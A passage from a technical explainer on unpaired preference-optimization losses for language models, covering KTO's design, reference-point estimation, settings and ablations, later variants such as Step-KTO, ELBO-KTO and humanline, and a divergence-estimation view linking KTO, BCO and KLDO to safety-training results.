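Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two human-aware losses (DPO and an offline version of PPO) with two losses outside the class, on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The human-aware losses did at least as well as the others at every size, but the gap was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The four losses differ in many respects, so we can't conclude from this comparison that being human-aware caused the improvement. SimPO is also a counterexample to the idea that human-aware losses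 do better, because it beat DPO in Meng and colleagues' experiments even though it has no reference model and so falls outside the class.

In the same comparison, offline PPO matched DPO on all the models except the largest, even though its reward was just +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. This result mattered more for KTO because it meant that a good-or-bad label seemed to be enough to train on.

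### Building the loss

KTO has four parts.

1. The score of a response is its log-ratio, $\log\rho(y)$.
2. The reference point is $z_0=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses to the prompt. This reflects an assumption that people judge a response against everything the model could have written.
3. The value function is logistic. The power function in prospect theory is numerically unstable in training, partly because its slope is infinite at the reference point. The logistic function is also steepest there, but its slope is finite, and it flattens in both directions. Beta sets how quickly it flattens.
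4. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ for desirable and undesirable responses replace the loss-aversion coefficient.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho(y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\log\rho(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable},\end{cases}$$

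where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the label of $y$. It only keeps the loss from being negative.

Training has made a desirable response with a log-ratio of 5 about 148 times as likely. With a reference point of 2, beta at 0.1 and both weights at 1, its value is $\sigma(0.3)=0.574$ and its loss is 0.426. If the response were labelled "undesirable", its value would be 0.426 and its loss 0.574. A desirable response with a log-ratio of 1 has also become more likely, but less so than the policy's typical response, so it counts as a loss relative to the reference point, with a value of 0.475.

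The KL divergence is a sensible baseline because it removes the offset $\beta\log Z(x)$ that DPO removes by subtraction. Averaging the implicit rewards of DPO's optimal policy $\pi^*$ over its own responses gives $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}[r(x,y')]-\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting this average from the implicit reward leaves

$$\beta\big(\log\rho^*(y)-z_0\big)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big].$$

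If KTO had an exact reference point for each prompt, it would count a response as a gain when that response is better than the policy's average response to the prompt, without needing a second response.

Write $u=\beta(\log\rho(y)-z_0)$. The gradient of the loss on one desirable response is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=-\,\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

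and for an undesirable response the sign is positive and the weight is $\lambda_U$. Training always raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. The reference point affects only how hard it pushes. In the example the factor $\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$ is 0.0245, close to its maximum of 0.025, which it reaches when the log-ratio equals the reference point.

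This formula treats $z_0$ as a constant, because KTO blocks the gradient through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues give stability as the reason, and a small case shows what could go wrong otherwise. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies KTO to a choice between two outcomes, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. If the policy gives the desirable outcome with probability $p$, then

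$$\log\rho-z_0=(1-p)\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This expression peaks when $p$ is about 0.78 and then falls towards zero, because an outcome that the policy nearly always produces can't be far above the policy's average. If the gradient flowed through $z_0$, a desirable example would stop raising $p$ at about 0.78. The loss on undesirable examples falls when $z_0$ rises, so training could then reduce it by moving the policy away from the reference model in any direction.

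Blocking the gradient also weakens Ethayarajh and colleagues' intuition for why KTO works. They argue that if the policy bluntly raises the log-ratio of a desirable response, the KL term rises too and cancels the progress, so the policy has to learn what specifically makes the response good. This is true of the value of the loss, but the gradient omits the effect of a step on $z_0$, so it does not steer training away from blunt changes. In practice, the reference point moves the steep part of the curve along with the policy, which keeps typical responses from saturating.

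### Estimating the reference point

An exact $z_0$ would require samples from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses in the microbatch, the group of examples that a processor handles at once. It pairs each prompt $x_i$ with the response $y_{i+1}$ of the next example, and the last prompt with the first response. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative:

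$$\hat z_0=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1, 4 and 2, the reference point for all four examples is their mean, 2. If the log-ratios are −3, −1, 2 and 0, their mean is −0.5, which is raised to 0 to give the reference point.

The mismatched pairs require an extra forward pass through the model. Using the log-ratios of the correctly matched responses would require no extra computation, but people or reward models often picked those responses for being clearly good or clearly bad, so their log-ratios tend to be extreme.

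The estimate is biased. The true KL divergence averages over responses that the policy would give to a prompt, but the estimate uses responses to other prompts, which the policy would hardly ever give to this one. The average log-ratio over these responses can be negative, although a KL divergence cannot. Replacing negative averages with zero reduces the variance but adds an upward bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that people's reference points are biased too, towards outputs they have recently judged, but this doesn't show that the two biases are similar.

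Sharing one number across a microbatch also prevents the offset $\beta\log Z(x)$, which varies by prompt, from cancelling. This could matter when good and bad labels come from different kinds of prompt. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on data in which most desirable responses came from one set of tasks and most undesirable ones from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both labels, KTO made the model worse on the tasks that had supplied the undesirable responses. Their own loss did too, until they reweighted the undesirable examples so that their prompts resembled those of the desirable ones.

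The reference point can be set to zero if developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the same desirable responses. KTO then mainly takes probability from undesirable responses and spreads it over many others, so the divergence stays small, the estimate soon approaches zero, and the extra forward pass adds little. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary when the reference model had no such fine-tuning or was fine-tuned on other data. TRL, a widely used training library, also offers an unpaired loss without a KL term. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation recommends that loss when the desirable responses are better than what the model would write by default.

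### Weights and training settings

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are rarely equally common. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

$$1\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\ \le\ \frac32.$$

With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. The interval comes from experiments and has no theoretical basis. On a mixture of three human-feedback datasets the best ratio was 4:3, whichever label was rarer, but on UltraFeedback it was 1:1. A ratio below 1 may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing excellent ones.

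The table compares the settings in the original paper with those in the TRL documentation.

| Setting | KTO paper | TRL documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-6}$ as a starting point | $5\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, usually at most $10^{-6}$ at a beta of 0.1 |
| Examples per update | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 |
| Examples per microbatch | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Beta | 0.1, with a range of 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
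| Weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable | 1:1 to 3:2 | 1:1 to 4:3 |

The learning rate matters most, and the two sources disagree about it. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times the best learning rate for DPO, because subtracting the reference point makes its scores smaller. Hugging Face sets a limit five times lower at the default beta and advises more passes over the data instead of a higher rate. If the rate is too high, the log-ratios of desirable and undesirable responses can both fall. Microbatch size also matters, because a large total batch does not improve the reference point if each microbatch is tiny.

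Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting beta below 0.1 when the model has already been fine-tuned on the same data, and above 0.1 when the reference model is already strong. They used 0.25 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

When beta is very small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the range of log-ratios that training reaches, so every example has a gradient weight of about $\beta/4$. KTO trained only on desirable examples is then nearly equivalent to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Consistent with this, KTO with only desirable data averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks at a beta of 0.01, compared with 29.7 for supervised fine-tuning. At a beta of 0.1, KTO averaged 31.1.

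Most public datasets contain pairs of responses. To use them with KTO, developers label the preferred response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. This is crude, since both responses in a pair may be good or both may be bad. For numerical ratings, developers can choose a threshold between desirable and undesirable, and give extreme ratings more weight.

### What happens when parts of the loss change

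Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. They started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a chat model based on Mistral-7B, and trained each version for one pass over UltraFeedback. In the table, GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH tests difficult reasoning, and TydiQA asks questions in several languages. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives win rates, and the average also includes tests of general knowledge and programming.

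| Version | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| Concave value function, $\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| Linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |
| No reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 | 38.8 |

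The shape of the value function matters far more than the reference point. With the concave function, the gradient factor for a desirable response is $\sigma(-u)$, whereas KTO's is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$. At $u=-3$, well below the reference point, the factor is 0.95 in the concave version and 0.045 in KTO. The concave version therefore puts the most weight on the examples that the policy gets most wrong, as DPO does. Its scores on the first two tests, 42.5 and 43.2, are close to the 40.0 and 44.1 that DPO reached on the same data. KTO's factor resembles that of EXO, which is also largest near a margin of zero and small for confidently misranked pairs.

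With the linear version, training can always reduce the loss further by making an undesirable response even less likely, and this probably damages the model. The score of 6.1 on BBH may exaggerate the damage, since that test requires an exact match and a model can fail it by using the wrong format. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained with the linear version still beat the starting model.

Fixing the reference point at zero lowered GSM8K by 4.0 points and BBH by 3.6. Zephyr-β-SFT had been fine-tuned on a different dataset, UltraChat, so the reference point should help here. But all the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test on 200 questions and a standard error of about 3.5 points for each score. The 4-point drop is well within the noise, while the 11-point drop for the concave function is about two standard errors of the difference. Several versions rank in the opposite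 order on TydiQA, where standard KTO scored 5 points below the starting model.

KTO without a reference model saves memory by treating every response as equally likely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The score relative to the reference point then becomes $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the policy. (Ethayarajh and colleagues print a minus sign before $H$, but their definitions give a plus sign.) This version did well at $\lambda_D=1.75$ but lost several points on GSM8K and BBH at 1.5 and 2.0.

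### How much prospect theory explains

These ablations favour a value function that flattens out on both sides of the reference point. They support prospect theory less than they appear to, because Kahneman and Tversky's function barely flattens. With $\alpha$ at 0.88, its slope at a distance of 100 from the reference point is still 58 percent of its slope at a distance of 1, compared with 0.02 percent for the logistic function with $\beta$ at 0.1. Their function is also unbounded, so over the range that matters in training it is closer to the linear version that failed. An upper limit on the loss helps most, and KTO gets this limit from the logistic function, which Ethayarajh and colleagues chose for numerical stability.

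KTO's default settings leave out loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory. Both weights are 1, and the recommended range gives desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried halving $\lambda_D$, so that undesirable examples counted twice as much as desirable ones, a ratio close to the median human loss aversion of 2.25. The score on BBH fell from 52.6 to 30.5, and on GSM8K from 53.5 to 47.0. The weights also depend on the label, not on the sign of $\log\rho(y)-z_0$, so a desirable response below the reference point still gets the weight for desirable responses, although prospect theory would count it as a loss.

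We can treat $\sigma(u)$ as a classifier's predicted probability that a response is desirable, with labels of 1 for desirable and 0 for undesirable. With both weights at 1, the KTO loss is the absolute difference between the label and the prediction, so it never exceeds 1. The concave version is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which grows without limit as the predicted probability of the correct label approaches 0. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* similarly calls KTO a variant of logistic regression.

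Jung and colleagues took the classifier view as their starting point. Their method, binary classifier optimization (BCO), uses cross-entropy with a shift $\delta$ in place of KTO's reference point. For a desirable response with implicit reward $a$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(a-\delta)$, and for an undesirable one with implicit reward $b$ it is $-\log\sigma(\delta-b)$. The sum is always larger than the DPO loss on the pair, because

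$$\big(1+e^{-(a-\delta)}\big)\big(1+e^{-(\delta-b)}\big)=1+e^{-(a-b)}+e^{-(a-\delta)}+e^{-(\delta-b)},$$

and the DPO loss is the logarithm of the first two terms on the right. Reducing the classifier's loss therefore lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss. The ceiling is lowest when $\delta$ is halfway between $a$ and $b$, so BCO uses a running estimate of the midpoint between the average rewards of desirable and undesirable responses.

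On Anthropic HH, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. Cross-entropy without a shift also did worse than DPO, but with the shift it beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. So an unbounded loss with a good baseline can compete with KTO, which is hard to reconcile with the poor result of the concave version in the KTO ablations. However, the two sets of experiments used different baselines and different tests. Jung and colleagues measured win rates, whereas the largest drops in the ablations were on mathematics and reasoning. Jung and colleagues also trained every method at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which may have been too low for KTO. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) favours BCO because it preserves informative gradients across examples, whereas KTO's gradient shrinks on the examples the model gets most wrong.

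Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that preferences alone miss part of what people value. If the reference point stays fixed, as their theorem assumes, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes the logistic values but not the preferences or the optimal policy. But if the reference point is the average reward, as in their definition of a human-aware loss, it rises by the same constant and the values don't change.

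Prospect theory led to a useful loss, but viewing it as a bounded classification loss with a baseline explains the evidence at least as well as prospect theory does. No experiment here measured how people value text, and Ethayarajh and colleagues think a value function fitted to monetary gambles is almost certainly the wrong one for text.

### Step-KTO, ELBO-KTO and humanline

Later work has changed the unit of feedback, the score and the reference model. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the loss to individual steps of a mathematical solution. A program checks the final answer, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labels each step as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference solution. Each step has its own reference point and its own log-ratio, conditioned on the steps before it. The total loss adds a KTO-style loss for the steps to the usual KTO loss for the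 whole solution, so training can reward a sound step even when the final answer is wrong.

Step-KTO improved only modestly on plain KTO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 53.4 percent of 500 competition problems at the start. After three rounds of generating solutions and training on them, it solved 63.2 percent with Step-KTO and 60.6 percent with KTO, a difference of 13 problems. For two 70-billion-parameter models, the differences after one round were 3 and 5 problems. Step labels also did little to reduce faulty reasoning beyond what KTO achieved without them. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a flawed step fell from 27.3 percent to 19.9 percent with Step-KTO and to 21.1 percent with KTO.

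In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in many positions in parallel rather than writing from left to right. Calculating the exact probability of a response takes too much computation in these models, so their method, ELBO-KTO, replaces each log-probability with an evidence lower bound (ELBO). It estimates the bound by masking several random fractions of the response and measuring how well the model restores the masked text. Using the same random masks for the policy and the reference model removes much of the noise from the difference between their estimates.

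Mismatched pairs would need further estimates of this kind, so ELBO-KTO sets the reference point to the average score of the batch's own responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues had avoided using those responses because they considered them unrepresentative. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, this average is the midpoint that BCO uses, and Jindal and colleagues prove that it minimises the sampling variance of the centred scores among baselines shared by a whole batch. Their bounds on bias cover only sampling noise, not the error from estimating the log-ratio as a difference between two lower bounds, which can be too high or too low. With another language model as judge, LLaDA-8B-Instruct trained with ELBO-KTO beat the original model in 65.9 percent of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3 percent on UltraFeedback.

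The humanline method adds the part of prospect theory that KTO omitted. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and Liu and colleagues argue that training should reflect this perceived distribution instead of the real one. They prove that the clipping in PPO is a special case of sampling from such a distribution, and they turn the idea into two changes that work with DPO, KTO and similar losses:

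1. Every $k$ steps, copy the policy's weights from just before the latest update into the reference model, which therefore no longer stays frozen.
2. Limit the density ratio of each token to a range, here 0.22 to 4.48, before computing the loss.

The table shows the results for KTO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The offline runs used a fixed dataset. In the online runs, the policy generated eight new responses for each prompt during training, and a reward model picked the best and worst.

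| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (%) | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 17.4 | 14.1 | 1,658 |
| Offline with humanline | 22.2 | 14.7 | 1,407 |
| Online | 22.5 | 19.5 | 1,744 |
| Online with humanline | 22.8 | 18.8 | 1,663 |

Humanline closes the gap between offline and online KTO on the length-corrected score, using a fraction of the resources needed to generate new data. The uncorrected win rate hardly changes because the responses become shorter. With a dataset of responses from Gemma2-9B-Instruct, both scores rose by 4 to 5 points. Data quality still matters. In a test with DPO, training on the quarter of responses that were least likely under the reference model gave clearly worse results.

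Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and the rest came from clipping. This, too, limits what we can learn about human perception from the results. When the reference model is only one update behind the policy, log-ratios probably stay close to zero. The logistic function is almost a straight line there, so the shape of KTO's value function would hardly affect training. The clipping range is based on the assumption that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary outcomes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed and that there are too many possible outputs to test it.

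## Unpaired losses as measures of the gap between good and bad responses

With equal weights, KTO measures a classifier's absolute error on good and bad labels. The lowest achievable error depends on how much the good responses differ from the bad ones. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, showed more generally that many preference losses estimate a divergence between the distribution of desirable responses, $\mathcal{D}^+$, and that of undesirable responses, $\mathcal{D}^-$. The f-divergence in f-DPO compares the policy with the reference model, whereas this divergence compares two parts of the dataset and is estimated using the policy.

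### The variational formula

Nobody knows the probability of every response under $\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{D}^-$, because a dataset contains only samples from them. Tangent lines make it possible to estimate an f-divergence from samples alone. A convex function $f$ lies on or above each of its tangents, and the tangent with slope $t$ is the line $tu-f^*(t)$, where

$$f^*(t)=\sup_u\{tu-f(u)\}$$

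is the convex conjugate of $f$. Now let the slope be a score $T(y)$ that depends on the response, set $u$ to the ratio $R(y)=\mathcal{D}^+(y)/\mathcal{D}^-(y)$, and average over $\mathcal{D}^-$. This gives a lower bound on the divergence, and the best choice of scores makes it exact:

$$D_f(\mathcal{D}^+,\mathcal{D}^-)=\sup_T\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[T(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[f^*(T(y))]\Big\}.$$

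The best score is $T(y)=f'(R(y))$. Nowozin and colleagues used the same formula to train image generators.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses.

| Response | Share of desirable data | Share of undesirable data | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 |

For $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^+\|\mathcal{D}^-)$, the generator is $u\log u$ and the conjugate is $e^{t-1}$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give an estimate of $1.5-0.964=0.536$. The best scores, $1+\log R$, are 2.10, 1.41 and −0.79, and they give the true divergence, $1.602-1=0.602$.

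To turn the formula into a loss, Haldar and colleagues take the score from the policy. They set $T(y)=g(r(y))$, where $r(y)=\beta\log\rho(y)$ is DPO's implicit reward and $g$ is an increasing function that keeps the score in the range where $f^*$ is finite. They call $g$ a link, but its input is the implicit reward, whereas f-DPO's link function has the implicit reward as its output. The loss is

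$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(r(y))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[f^*(g(r(y)))\big].$$

Each response has its own term in the loss, so the data need not come in pairs. If the policy can produce the best scores, the lowest possible loss is $-D_f(\mathcal{D}^+,\mathcal{D}^-)$. Training raises the estimate of this divergence towards its true value, which depends only on the data.

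### From divergences to KTO, BCO and KLDO

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists a function $g$ for each of six divergences. The table shows the resulting losses and the value of each divergence in the example. The squared Hellinger distance has the generator $(\sqrt u-1)^2$.

| Divergence | Loss on a desirable response | Loss on an undesirable response | Divergence in the example |
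|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $-\frac12\sigma(r)$ | $\frac12\sigma(r)$ | 0.500 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $-\log 2\sigma(r)$ | $-\log 2\sigma(-r)$ | 0.313 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^+\|\mathcal{D}^-)$ | $-r$ | $e^{r-1}$ | 0.602 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^-\|\mathcal{D}^+)$ | $e^{-r}$ | $r-1$ | 0.774 |
| Squared Hellinger | $e^{-r}-1$ | $e^{r}-1$ | 0.327 |
| Chi-squared | $-r$ | $r+\frac14r^2$ | 1.267 |

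Total variation gives a KTO-type loss. With both weights at 1 and the reference point at zero, the sum of KTO's average losses on desirable and undesirable responses is $1-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[\sigma(r)]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[\sigma(r)]$. Its lowest possible value is 1 minus the total variation, as *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* states. In the example this is 0.5, because the best classifier accepts A and B and rejects C, wrongly rejecting 10 percent of the desirable responses and wrongly accepting 40 percent of the undesirable ones.

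The version in the table reaches only half the total variation. The formula allows scores from $-\frac12$ to $\frac12$, but $\frac12\sigma(r)$ only takes values between 0 and $\frac12$, so the lowest loss in the example is −0.25 instead of −0.5. Using $\sigma(r)-\frac12$ would cover the whole range and give the exact value. This change would double the gradient and leave the best policy unchanged.

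The Jensen–Shannon divergence corresponds, up to a constant, to cross-entropy, the loss BCO uses. With the averages for the two labels again added together, the lowest possible cross-entropy is $\log 4$ minus the divergence, for a minimum of 1.07 in the example. A classifier reaches it by giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.14 of being desirable. Jung and colleagues had justified the same loss as an upper bound on the DPO loss.

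$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^+\|\mathcal{D}^-)$ gives KLDO, the new method in the 2025 paper. That paper uses a different variational formula for the same divergence, the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLDO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[r(y)]+\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[e^{r(y)}\big].$$

KLDO's gradient weights each undesirable response by $e^{r}$, so it most strongly penalizes those with the highest implicit reward. Gradients from small batches are biased because the loss takes the logarithm of an average, which differs from the average of the logarithms. KLDO reduces this bias with a moving average of $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[e^r]$.

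DPO fits less neatly because its loss depends on the difference between two rewards and so does not split into one term for each label. Haldar and colleagues assign it its own divergence, which has no closed form. This divergence levels off when $\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{D}^-$ are far apart, which they use to explain DPO's weak results on safety data.

### What happens to the offsets

In this account, KTO's reference point seems to matter only because a policy can't produce every function $T$, since its probabilities for a prompt must add up to one. If $T$ could be any function, subtracting a constant from every implicit reward wouldn't affect the best estimate.

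Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. A policy that never gives C can make A and B only about 1.5 times as likely as under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, their implicit rewards are then about 0.04, so $\sigma(r)$ is 0.51, but an exact estimate of total variation requires it to be near 1. The best estimate a policy can give here is about 0.26, while the true value is 0.5.

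Subtracting a negative offset would solve this problem by raising every score. KTO's reference point is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the scores of desirable responses. BCO's shift $\delta$, the midpoint between the average rewards for the two labels, can become negative. As training lowers the implicit rewards of undesirable responses, $\delta$ falls too, and the rewards of desirable responses end up well above it. KLDO needs no such shift, because adding a constant to every reward changes its two terms by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel.

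If good and bad labels come from different kinds of prompt, part of the divergence comes from the prompts, and no change in the responses can affect it. BCO reweights the undesirable examples to remove this part. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether its label was a thumbs-up. Each undesirable example's weight is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up divided by that of a thumbs-down, so an undesirable response to a prompt with a 20 percent chance of a thumbs-up gets a weight of 0.25. This correction assumes that the two datasets differ only in which prompts they contain.

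### The optimal policies

If the policy can match the best scores up to an offset for each prompt, the optimal policy is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by a factor that depends on $R$. The last column shows how much the relative probability of A and B changes in the example when beta is 0.1.

| Divergence | Factor applied to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Change in A relative to B |
|---|---|---|
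| Total variation | Constant if $R>1$, zero if $R<1$ | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | $R^{1/(2\beta)}$ | 32 |
| Jensen–Shannon, both KL directions | $R^{1/\beta}$ | 1,024 |
| Chi-squared | $e^{2(R-1)/\beta}$ | $10^{13}$ |

Under total variation, the optimal policy gives zero probability to responses that are more common in the undesirable data and keeps the others in their original proportions. The published formula takes the logarithm of a negative number when $R<1$ because it covers only half the range, but the loss still drives those responses' probabilities to zero. The all-or-nothing rule is an idealisation. Without an offset, the best policy in the example gives A about 80 percent and B 20 percent, whereas keeping the reference proportions would give them 62 and 38.

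The table shows that Jensen–Shannon and the two KL directions have the same optimum, which is hard to see from their losses. Squared Hellinger has the same optimum at half the beta. With enough data and training, the choice among them should not matter, so any difference between them in an experiment has to come from how training proceeds, the limited data or the missing offsets.

The ratio $R$ also differs from the reward in DPO's derivation. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) gives a formula for the distribution of responses at each rank. If two responses come from the same source and a judge always picks the better one, the formula implies $R=F/(1-F)$, where $F$ is the share of the source's responses that are worse than the given response. A response that beats 90 percent of the others has a ratio of 9, whether it is slightly or far better.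 The optimal policy therefore depends on which other responses are in the dataset.

In principle, the lowest achievable loss also measures how much a policy can learn from a dataset, because no policy can reduce the loss much if good and bad responses hardly differ. But the training loss is a poor estimate of this limit. In most datasets each response appears only once, with one label, so a large enough model can memorise the labels and reach a low training loss even if the good and bad responses come from identical distributions. Checking whether the gap is real therefore requires measuring the loss on held-out responses.

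### KLDO and the separation of safe and harmful prompts

Haldar and colleagues developed the theory to explain why a model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts form separate clusters after safety training. Their theorem shows that, for data in which the right response depends on whether the prompt is safe, the optimal policy's response reveals the prompt's safety more often than chance. The prediction is stronger for compliance–refusal data, in which the desirable response is to help with a safe prompt and refuse a harmful one, and the undesirable response is the opposite.

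The theorem covers responses, but the link to internal representations is empirical. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, the distance between the two clusters correlated at −0.82 with the success rate of attacks from the SALAD benchmark. This doesn't show that separation causes robustness, since better safety training could produce both.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack columns give the share of attacks that succeeded, and ToxiGen measures how well the model recognises toxic statements.

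| Loss | Separation | AdvBench attacks (%) | SALAD attacks (%) | ToxiGen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.62 | 59.13 | 45.91 |
| KTO | 4.25 | 0.96 | 56.90 | 53.48 |
| BCO | 11.77 | 0.58 | 45.42 | 53.83 |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.19 | 49.78 | 56.97 |

KLDO and BCO each score best on two measures. The paper's overall robustness score is 92.0 for KLDO, 76.0 for BCO and 5.6 for DPO, but this score exaggerates differences that are often modest in the original units. Across five models of up to 7 billion parameters, the average rank was 1.4 for KLDO, 1.6 for BCO and 3.8 for DPO. KLDO did not reduce helpfulness on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench.

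The choice of training data mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. Training with KLDO on ordinary preference data instead of compliance–refusal data lowered the overall score from 92.0 to 60.8 on Qwen and from 95.0 to 31.1 on Llama 3.2.

### Testing the correspondence

*f-GRPO & Beyond* compared the established losses with the plain divergence losses on the same compliance–refusal data, which is the most direct test of whether the divergence determines how a loss behaves. The robustness score combines separation, two attack benchmarks and ToxiGen.

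| Loss | Robustness, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Robustness, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.6 | 37.5 |
| KTO | 37.3 | 46.3 |
| Total variation | 57.4 | 69.3 |
| BCO | 55.9 | 59.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 61.2 | 57.8 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^+\|\mathcal{D}^-)$ | 47.3 | 53.7 |
| Squared Hellinger | 74.8 | 65.2 |
| Chi-squared | 60.9 | 84.0 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^-\|\mathcal{D}^+)$ | 80.0 | 80.6 |

BCO and the plain Jensen–Shannon loss have similar scores, as expected from the theory, and BCO's shift brought no consistent gain. KTO scores at least 20 points below the plain total variation loss at both sizes, although both losses correspond to the same divergence in theory. They differ mainly in the reference point, which supports the argument that KTO's offset hinders the estimate. However, Haldar and colleagues give only one score per setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

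The three losses with the same optimum also differ widely. $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^-\|\mathcal{D}^+)$ is 27 to 33 points above $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^+\|\mathcal{D}^-)$. $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^+\|\mathcal{D}^-)$ falls below BCO at both sizes, whereas KLDO ranked slightly above BCO in 2025. The 2025 paper argued that KL suits safety training because it is the most sensitive to large gaps between distributions, but such a large difference between two versions of the same divergence suggests that the form of the loss is responsible.

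The missing offset probably explains part of it. The plain version, with terms $-r$ and $e^{r-1}$, has its optimum at $r=1+\log R$, but a policy's log-ratios can't average above zero under the reference model. At the start of training, when $r=0$, this loss pushes desirable responses up with a weight of 1 and undesirable ones down with a weight of 0.37. In KLDO's logarithmic form the two weights are equal.

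High robustness came with some loss in instruction following. On the 7-billion-parameter model, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^-\|\mathcal{D}^+)$ scored 51.9 percent on IFEval, which tests this ability, compared with 56.6 percent for KTO. None of the three tests of general ability in this comparison measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, although refusing too much is the most obvious way to score well against attacks.

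### Ranked lists: f-RPO

In October 2026, Haldar, Xing and Song extended the approach to rankings of several responses. Their method, f-RPO, counts each response partly as desirable and partly as undesirable, depending on its rank. The table shows the weights for a list of five responses.

| Rank | Weight as desirable | Weight as undesirable |
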